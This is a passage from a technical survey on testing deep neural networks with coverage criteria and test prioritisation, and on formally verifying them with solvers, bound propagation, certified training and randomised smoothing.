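The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all $x$" where the one above has "for some $x$". Read literally, it counts only the neurons that every test activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. The paper's wording makes clear that "for some $x$" was intended, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the version above. Huang and colleagues describe neuron coverage as the network counterpart of statement coverage.

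Bollig's network for the exact maximum of two numbers has three hidden neurons, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$. With $t = 0$, the input (3, 2) activates the first two and (−5, −3) activates the last, so two tests reach 100% coverage. In neither test is $x_2$ the larger of two positive numbers. The problem is worse in Bollig's other network, which only resembles a maximum. It fails on (−5, −3) because that input switches every hidden neuron off, so a tester who keeps only the tests that raise neuron coverage would discard the one that exposes this failure.

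The threshold also greatly affects measured coverage. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input covers 67% of the neurons at $t = 0$ and 17% at $t = 0.75$. Differences in threshold probably explain much of the disagreement over how hard the criterion is to satisfy. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly 100%, and adds that misbehaviour can still turn up after coverage is complete.

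### How DeepXplore searches

DeepXplore combines neuron coverage with differential testing. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed that they all assign to the same class $c$. It then picks one network $j$ at random, picks a neuron $n$ that no test has activated so far, and alters the input $x$ to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

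Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The sum keeps the other networks confident in $c$, the subtracted term pushes network $j$ towards a different answer, and the last term pushes the untested neuron to activate. The tester sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to balance the three terms.

DeepXplore uses the networks' derivatives to calculate how each pixel affects this total, then changes all the pixels by a small step in the direction that increases the total. Training uses the same calculus but holds the input fixed and changes the weights. After each step, DeepXplore checks whether network $j$ disagrees with the others. If so, it saves the input, records which neurons were active and moves on to another seed.

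Unrestricted changes would soon produce noise, so Pei and colleagues limited what the search could do. It could make a whole image lighter or darker, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it could only add entries to the file that lists the app's components and permissions, not remove them, so that the app would still work.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. From 2,000 seeds for each network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused a disagreement. One of these inputs, a slightly darkened picture of a bend, made a steering network turn right into the guardrail, although it had correctly turned left on the original picture. DeepXplore's inputs also covered 34.4%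 more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples.

These results show that DeepXplore finds disagreements, but they don't show that neuron coverage helps it find them. Pei and colleagues tested this by running the digit experiment with the coverage term on ($\lambda_2 = 1$) and off ($\lambda_2 = 0$). Over three pairs of runs, turning it on raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. They argue that the smaller set is better because it is more diverse. They measure diversity by the average distance between an altered image and its seed, which rose by 7% to 30%. But that distance measures how much the tool changed each picture, so a tool that altered every picture heavily in the same way would also score well.

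They also argue that different neurons respond to different features. In a digit network with 268 neurons, a typical image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 46. So tests from more classes cover more neurons. But a tester can count the classes directly, and these figures give little evidence about whether neuron coverage reveals faults within a class.

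### Finer criteria

Other researchers responded to the coarseness of neuron coverage by dividing each neuron's behaviour more finely. DeepGauge, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. *Multisection coverage* splits that range into $k$ equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. If $S_{n,m}$ is section $m$ of neuron $n$,

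$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \big|\{\,m : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n, x) \in S_{n,m}\,\}\big|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and that range is split into $k = 5$ equal sections. Tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections. An output of 12 reaches none, but it counts towards *boundary coverage*, the share of regions above and below the training ranges that the tests enter. The idea is that an output outside a neuron's usual range may be a sign of unusual behaviour. DeepGauge also includes criteria based on which neurons are most active in their layer.

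Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical flight software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if A and B", a tester could use one test with both true, one with only A false and one with only B false. In the network version, the decision is a neuron and the conditions are the neurons in the layer before it. One of the four criteria requires two inputs between which exactly one condition neuron switches on or off and the decision neuron switches too. The other three also accept large changes in value. These criteria capture how neurons affect each other, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly with layer size. Two adjacent layers of 200 neurons contain 40,000 pairs.

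Kim, Feldt and Yoo took a different approach in 2019 with *surprise adequacy*, which measures how unlike the training data a test is from the network's point of view. Let $a(x)$ be the list of activations that the input $x$ produces in a chosen layer. In the distance-based version, $x_a$ is the training example of the predicted class with the most similar activations, $x_b$ is the example of any other class closest to $x_a$, and

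$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|a(x) - a(x_a)\|}{\|a(x_a) - a(x_b)\|}.$$

A test at distance 2 from its own class, where the next class is 8 away, scores 2/8, or 0.25, and is unsurprising. If those distances are 6 and 4, the score is 1.5, and the network's answer is worth checking. The likelihood-based version estimates how probable the test's activations are, given those seen in training. To turn either score into a coverage criterion, the tester divides its range into buckets and counts how many contain at least one test.

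Coverage can also guide *fuzzing*. A coverage-guided fuzzer for ordinary code makes random changes to its inputs and keeps any input that reaches new code, as a starting point for further changes. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow published in 2018, does the same for networks. It treats an input as new if the network's activations on it are far enough from those on every input kept so far. Odena and Goodfellow used it to look for inputs that cause numerical errors or make a network and a lower-precision copy give different answers. A computer can recognise both failures without labels, so TensorFuzz avoids much of the oracle problem. Odena and Goodfellow were machine learning researchers, so the idea of coverage had spread beyond software testing within a year of DeepXplore.

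### Whether higher scores mean better tests

The evidence for these criteria came mostly from adversarial examples. The DeepGauge paper, for instance, reported that adding adversarial examples to a test set tended to raise its coverage, and concluded that high coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper by Li and colleagues, disputed that reasoning. Its preliminary exploration found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse there. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find failures almost anywhere in that space. The paper concluded that this search was more likely than coverage to explain the successes of high-coverage testing.

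Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger study, using more than 6,100 hours of graphics-processor time. They trained 25 networks to recognise digits or small colour pictures, attacked each with three methods, and retrained a separate copy on the results of each attack, which gave them 100 networks in all. They then compared coverage with two measures of robustness, one of which was the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input has to move before the network's answer changes. Neuron coverage had a weak correlation with CLEVER scores, in the wrong direction, of between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. It had no significant correlation with the other measure. The only positive result was a weak one for a boundary criterion on the colour pictures.

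These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network for a given task. The correlations show that networks in which those images activated more neurons were slightly less robust. They don't show which of two test sets is better for one network, which is what a tester wants to know. In the retraining experiment, which comes closer to answering that question, Dong and colleagues checked whether the adversarial examples that added more coverage also led to larger gains in robustness. They found no such link for any criterion.

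Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests by adding a term to two standard attacks that pushes the neurons in each layer towards similar levels of activity, which raises neuron coverage. Using different settings, they generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in total. Of 64 results on defect detection, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation with neuron coverage, while 33 showed a negative one. The images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose, with 44 of 64 results linking higher coverage to less natural images and only 1 linking it strongly to more natural ones. The networks' answers also tended to become more concentrated on a few classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others.

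Part of this follows from the design, because an attack that must also activate neurons has a second goal and will often do worse at the first. The same trade-off appeared in the DeepXplore runs, where the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't conclude that it is useless. A tester who simply increases it may lose things that matter more, including valid inputs.

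Yan and colleagues tested whether retraining a network on higher-coverage tests improves it. They used DeepHunter, a fuzzer that applies DeepGauge's criteria, to build training sets with increasing coverage, and retrained eight networks on them. The networks' accuracy under attack did not rise steadily with coverage. Coverage-guided tools also made larger and more visible changes to the images than ordinary attacks did. They compare using such images to giving a program inputs that violate its preconditions.

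Yang and colleagues repeated this work with satellite images and a larger network, and added what is probably the most direct test of whether coverage identifies better tests. They generated altered images that fooled the network, divided them into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on one group or the other. If coverage identifies better tests, the first group should have produced better networks. The networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures of quality, with $p$-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but because every image in both groups had fooled the network, the comparison separates the effect of coverage from the effect of finding mistakes. Attacks that follow the gradient also found significantly more failures than the coverage-guided tools did.

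### Choosing which tests to label

All these experiments rely heavily on adversarial examples, which may poorly represent the mistakes a network makes in ordinary use. *Test prioritisation* is a better way to study those mistakes. A company running a deployed system may collect far more inputs than it can afford to label, so it wants people to check the most likely mistakes first. Coverage and surprise scores can both rank inputs without labels.

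So can the network's own uncertainty. A classifier's last step usually turns its outputs into probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ that add up to 1, a calculation known as softmax. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020, scores each input by how widely these probabilities are spread:

$$\mathrm{DeepGini}(x) = 1 - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x)^2.$$

An input with predicted probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a DeepGini score of about 0.04, and one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.62, so people would check the second input first. Feng and colleagues reported that DeepGini beat neuron and surprise coverage. Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), using code they wrote without consulting the original code. They compared 39 methods on four tasks and trained 100 networks for each task to average out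 the randomness of training.

Their measure is close to 100% when the misclassified inputs are few and all come first, and about 50% when the order is random. The table shows some of the results on ordinary test data and the time each method took to sort a set of digit images. The coverage rows are for methods that sort inputs by how much each one covers by itself.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Colour pictures | Film reviews | Time (digits) |
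|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage ($t = 0.75$) | 38.6% | 41.3% | 48.6% | 26.5% | 11 s |
| Multisection coverage ($k = 2$) | 41.0% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 51.4% | 39 s |
| Boundary coverage | 54.0% | 38.7% | 49.2% | 60.1% | 43 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 76.7% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 1,060 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 1 s |
| One minus the top probability | 98.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 1 s |

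Most of the coverage scores did no better than random order, and neuron coverage did worse on all four tasks. On film reviews, putting the inputs with the *lowest* neuron coverage first would have scored about 73.5%, as good as DeepGini. Perhaps the network responds more strongly to reviews that are easy for it to classify. Surprise scores did much better than coverage, but they took far longer to compute than DeepGini and none matched it overall.

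DeepGini had no real advantage either. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between it and subtracting the highest probability from 1, which is about the simplest measure of uncertainty. They also found that the original experiment had overstated DeepGini's performance by using adversarial examples. Such attacks usually alter an image just enough to change the network's answer, so the output still shows high uncertainty. On digits with realistic corruptions such as blur and noise, DeepGini scored more than 10 points below the 98% that Feng and colleagues had reported.

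The comparison is a little unfair to coverage in two respects. Weiss and Tonella used only two sections per neuron for multisection coverage, because the thousands used in the earlier study took too long to compute. Their measure also counts every misclassified input as a separate fault, so a method that finds 50 blurry sevens scores better than one that finds ten different kinds of mistake, although a developer may learn more from the ten. Coverage is supposed to encourage that kind of variety. But when Weiss and Tonella chose each test for the coverage it added to the tests before it, neuron coverage did worse than random order on every task. Uncertainty also has a limitation, since it cannot flag mistakes that the network makes confidently.

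### A redesigned criterion

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that the existing criteria had little correlation with the quality of a test set, but thought the fault lay in their design. Their work, which appeared at ICSE in 2023, lists eight requirements. A coverage criterion should:

1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, without cutting it into on and off;
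2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. describe how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. distinguish dense regions of that distribution from sparse ones;
5. be able to use knowledge from the training data;
6. work as matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly;
7. allow quick updates when new tests arrive;
8. have no settings that the tester must choose.

Yuan and colleagues then proposed Neural Coverage, or NLC, which they designed to meet all eight. NLC measures how widely a layer's activations spread out. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it takes the covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ of every pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ across the tests. This is the variance when $i = j$, and otherwise it measures how much the two neurons vary together. The score adds up the absolute values and then adds the layers:

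$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\Sigma_{ij}|, \qquad \mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \mathrm{NLC}_l.$$

In its developers' experiments, NLC did better than the older criteria at ranking test sets and at guiding the search for new tests. Their code has more than 250 stars on GitHub.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue in their ICSE 2026 critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. They have some stake in the matter, since two of the five reviewers helped invent surprise adequacy and the other three built DeepCrime, the fault-planting tool that the review recommends as a yardstick. But anyone can check their main objection by hand.

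Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because it can't undo what earlier tests exercised. Take a network with a single neuron, for which NLC is just the variance. Two tests produce the activations +10 and −10. Their mean is 0, so the variance is $(100 + 100)/2 = 100$. Now add two tests with activations +5 and −5. The variance becomes

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5.$$

The larger set contains every test in the smaller one but has a lower score. The extra tests might even be the useful ones if they come from borderline cases.

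Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem, so they updated the score only when it rises and left out new tests that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two change nothing. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect in practice. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and by 7.46% to 10.42% for those trained on ImageNet. Differences of that size could easily change which of two similar test sets looks better.

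Adding up the covariances also discards much of the information in them. Kim and colleagues give two sets of covariances for three neurons. In one, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the other, only the first and third vary together, twice as strongly. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases, so NLC gives both the same score. Layers that produce much larger numbers also dominate the sum. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the score mostly measures that layer, although it is meant to describe the whole network.

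They also question how Yuan and colleagues decided that NLC was better. There was no agreed way to rank test sets, so Yuan and colleagues assumed rankings and checked which criteria reproduced them. For example, they assumed that 10,000 ordinary test images should score higher than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that don't alter the network's answer. Only NLC gave that order. Kim and colleagues built both kinds of set for CIFAR-10 and ran them on 101 networks with faults planted by DeepCrime. The ordinary images detected 44 of the faults and the altered ones detected 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed order isn't always right.

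NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop, which was the original purpose of coverage. Kim and colleagues trace this to two of the eight requirements. Without thresholds or settings, a criterion has no list of things to exercise, and so no percentage to report. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which distinguishes the two sets of covariances, but admit that the score could still fall when tests are added.

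### What testers still use coverage for

Research on coverage continues. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys it, and newer work includes criteria for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech, and criteria that look for causal links between neurons. So far, the case for using any of these criteria on language models is weak. In Weiss and Tonella's study, neuron coverage gave its worst result on the film-review classifier, which was a transformer, as language models are. Outside research, Cannavale and colleagues found no test file that relied mainly on neuron coverage.

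Most independent studies have failed to support the claim that tests with higher neuron coverage reveal more faults. Code coverage may not predict fault detection much better, but developers can still use it to find untested code. A tester can rarely work out from an inactive neuron which test is missing.

Activations still seem useful as a rough signal of novelty. A fuzzer needs a rule for choosing which inputs to keep, and Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could help there, apart from the problem of falling scores. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) applied coverage-guided testing to a system that detects people in crowded scenes. Researchers have also used surprise scores to choose which data to label, including in an industrial study of autonomous driving. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments, distance-based surprise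 was about as good as uncertainty at picking examples for retraining, though the gains over random choice were small.

Testers can also measure coverage of the inputs. A method published by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa in 2023 uses a variational autoencoder to describe each image by a short list of features, then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, this score correlates strongly with fault detection. The method also restores the tester's ability, lost with neuron coverage, to see what kind of input to try next, because the autoencoder can in principle turn a missing combination back into an image.

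## Proving properties of networks: from logic solvers to bound propagation

A proof covers every possible input, whereas even tests that reach full coverage try only a tiny fraction of them. In 2010 verifiers could handle networks of about 20 neurons. They can now prove properties of some networks with more than a hundred million weights, although the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a proof is.

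### The verification question

If $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs, the question for a network $f$ and a set of inputs $X$ is whether

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y.$$

Many verifiers answer it by searching for a counterexample or showing that none exists.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. In practice, soundness can fail because verifiers have bugs and computers round numbers.

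The methods are easiest to compare on a tiny network:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ never exceeds 1. Suppose the verifier has to prove the weaker claim that $y \le 1.5$.

### Logic solvers and the collision-avoidance networks

Pulina and Tacchella built their 2010 method on a logic solver, a kind of program that engineers already used to check hardware and software. A solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. Their networks had a smooth, S-shaped activation function that the solver couldn't handle, so they enclosed the curve in a staircase of boxes. If the solver found no counterexample for the staircase version, the real network had none either. If it found one, they ran the real network on it, and if the network behaved correctly there, the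 program made the steps smaller and tried again. Smaller steps make the answer more precise but give the solver many more cases to consider, and the method did not scale far beyond toy networks.

ReLU networks need no staircase, because they are already made of linear pieces. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented at CAV in 2017, takes advantage of this. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex could handle each linear piece of a network separately, but there may be $2^N$ pieces for $N$ ReLUs. Reluplex therefore puts off choosing between them. For each ReLU it keeps two variables, the value $z$ that goes in and the value $a$ that comes out, and it starts by ignoring the rule that connects them:

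1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If there are none, there is no counterexample.
2. Look for a ReLU where $a$ differs from $\max(0, z)$. If every ReLU is correct, the values are a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, change $z$ or $a$ to make that ReLU correct, and go back to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU keeps coming up, split the problem into two cases, $z \ge 0$ with $a = z$ and $z \le 0$ with $a = 0$, and solve each separately.

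In the tiny network, a counterexample needs $y > 1.5$. Reluplex might begin with $x = 0$, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0.6$, which gives $y = 1.6$. The first ReLU is wrong because its input is 0 but its output is 1. Moving $x$ to 1 corrects it, but now the second ReLU has an input of −1 and should output 0, which brings $y$ down to 1. The corrections can go back and forth until Reluplex splits on the first ReLU. If $x \ge 0$, the second ReLU is off and $y = x \le 1$. If $x \le 0$, the first is off and $y = -x \le 1$. Neither case allows $y > 1.5$, so no counterexample exists. On larger networks, the method saves time because many ReLUs never need splitting.

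Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. Its designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which the networks approximate in a few megabytes. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons. It takes five readings, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer.

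This is an unusually good subject for verification because there are only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, so people can write down properties that matter for safety and cover large regions of the input space. The networks became the field's standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

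### Why there is no fast method for every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would yield fast methods for all the others. Here the proposed solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it.

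To see why finding one is hard, take 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses such as "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q - p - r)$$

outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, an output $y_1$ equal to 1 minus their sum reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs like 0.5 could still cheat, so a second output $y_2$ adds up a penalty for each variable:

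$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - 1).$$

The penalty is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. An input with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore exists exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network, or even just on those with a single hidden layer, could solve 3-SAT quickly.

The competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all of them. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. How hard they are depends on how many ReLUs a verifier has to split.

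### Mixed-integer programming

The choice between on and off can also go to commercial optimisation software. In a *mixed-integer program*, some variables may take any value and others must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake published a well-known version for networks at ICLR in 2019. Suppose that a ReLU's input $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Four constraints and a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1 describe the ReLU exactly:

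$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

With $\delta = 1$, the last constraint becomes $a \le z$, so $a = z$ and the neuron is on. With $\delta = 0$, the third constraint forces $a = 0$ and the neuron is off. The optimiser then maximises $y$. If the maximum is at most 1.5, the property holds.

A ReLU whose input can't change sign is called *stable* and needs no switch. With tight limits $l$ and $u$, a verifier can identify many stable neurons before the slow search starts. Much of the later progress came from computing these limits faster and more accurately.

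### Bounds instead of exact answers

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s to analyse ordinary programs, gives up exactness to gain speed. It passes the whole set $X$ through the network, enclosed in a simple shape that contains every value that could occur. If the output shape lies inside $Y$, the property holds. If part of it lies outside $Y$, the answer is unknown, because the network may never produce the values in that part. In 2018, AI², by Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich, brought the method to neural networks with several layers and thousands of neurons.

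The simplest shape is a box, which gives each value its own interval. In the tiny network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ both lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove $y \le 1.5$. The two ReLUs can't both output 1, since the first does so only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = -1$, but a box can't represent this.

A *zonotope* does record it. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) describes a zonotope by a centre $a$ and a table of coefficients $A$:

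$$\{\,A\nu + a : \nu \in [-1, 1]^k\,\}.$$

Values that depend on the same entry of $\nu$ move together. In the example, let $x = \nu$. On this range $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ always lies between $x/2$ and $(x+1)/2$, so the analysis can replace it with $0.5\nu + 0.25 + 0.25\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The other ReLU becomes $-0.5\nu + 0.25 + 0.25\eta_2$. When the two are added, $\nu$ cancels:

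$$y = 0.5 + 0.25\,\eta_1 + 0.25\,\eta_2,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi admits that abstract interpretation can make "stupid mistakes" when its shapes are too loose, but says that it works well in practice. It is the basis of PyRAT, a verifier that Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe as using several such shapes to check safety and robustness.

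*Linear bound propagation* works with straight lines instead. Its best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2018. Singh and colleagues arrived at something very similar from abstract interpretation. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

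The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. (It is also what the mixed-integer constraints leave if $\delta$ may be a fraction.) With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, and therefore

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

This proves the property without any search. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's ReLUs with lines until the bound depends only on the input. To compute an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the weight is positive and the lower line where the weight is negative.

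The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. In the example, slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ give $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$. Equal slopes yield $y \ge 0$, which is exact, while slopes of 1 and 0 yield only $y \ge -1$. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to improve the slopes, much as training improves weights. These computations are matrix arithmetic, so graphics processors do them quickly. However, each replaced ReLU leaves a gap between the lines and the true function, and in a deep network these gaps can add up until the bound is useless.

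### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to decide the question, a verifier can split the question into cases and bound each one. In the tiny network, intervals gave $y \le 2$. If the verifier splits at $x = 0$, then for $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0, so intervals now give $y \le 1$. The other half gives the same bound. If a case is still undecided, the verifier splits it again.

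Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that earlier exact methods, including Reluplex and mixed-integer programming, were all forms of *branch and bound*. A verifier can split the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu with its five inputs, or split a ReLU into its on and off cases, which works better for images with thousands of pixels. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, ignoring rounding errors, but it may have to check $2^N$ cases for a network with $N$ ReLUs.

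β-CROWN, from 2021, made this fast. Earlier tools usually ran a linear programming solver on each case. β-CROWN instead adds conditions such as "this neuron is on" directly to the bound calculation, each with an adjustable multiplier β, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at the same time. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both improvements with mixed-integer programming for smaller networks and with extra constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states.

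SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if those fail. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, nearly half, without any splitting. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, though part of the gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 problems.

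### Training networks that a verifier can handle

A verifier can only prove what is true, and ordinary networks are usually not robust. *Certified training* deals with this by changing the network. Ordinary training lowers the error on each training image. The simplest form of certified training, which Gowal and colleagues made practical in 2018, instead passes a box around each image through the network and lowers the worst error that the resulting intervals allow. This narrows the intervals, so a verifier that uses little compute can prove more about the network.

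There is a theoretical reason to think this could work well. Albarghouthi describes results that extend the universal approximation theorem, under which networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The results show that for any given network, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be verified even with plain intervals. But the known construction probably needs exponentially many neurons.

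In practice, certified training lowers accuracy a lot. Ladner and colleagues list results for recent networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves robustness. They give the change allowed to each colour value in steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

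| Network | Allowed change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 steps | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 steps | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Two steps are invisible to the eye, and eight are barely noticeable. The last column makes the certified figures harder to interpret. The wide network in the second row is robust on at least 60.3% of the images, and on 74.6% if every undecided case is robust. For the network in the first row, the range is 66.0% to 72.6%. Because the ranges overlap, these results don't show which network is more robust.

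*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form at ICML in 2019. They add random noise to the input many times, run the classifier $f$ on every noisy copy, and take the most common answer. This defines a new, smoothed classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

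Moving the input a little only shifts the cloud of noise a little, so it can't change the probabilities by much. If the top class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within the distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64.

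The classifier $f$ can have any size and complexity, because the argument doesn't depend on its internal structure. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5, when exact verifiers could not handle networks close to that size. But the guarantee applies only to $g$, not to $f$ itself, and $g$ needs thousands of runs of $f$ for one answer. The guarantee is also statistical, since $p$ is estimated from samples and there is a small chance that the estimate is too high. Finally, $R$ is the length of the whole change, which can be tiny for each colour value. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so if a change of length 0.64 is spread evenly over all of them, each moves by less than half a step on the 255-step scale.

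### How far machine learning researchers took it over

Formal methods researchers developed Reluplex and published it at CAV. The α,β-CROWN team lists seven papers as the basis of its verifier, six of which appeared at NeurIPS or ICLR. Their co-authors include well-known machine learning researchers such as Cho-Jui Hsieh and Zico Kolter. Research on certified training and randomised smoothing has appeared almost entirely at machine learning conferences.

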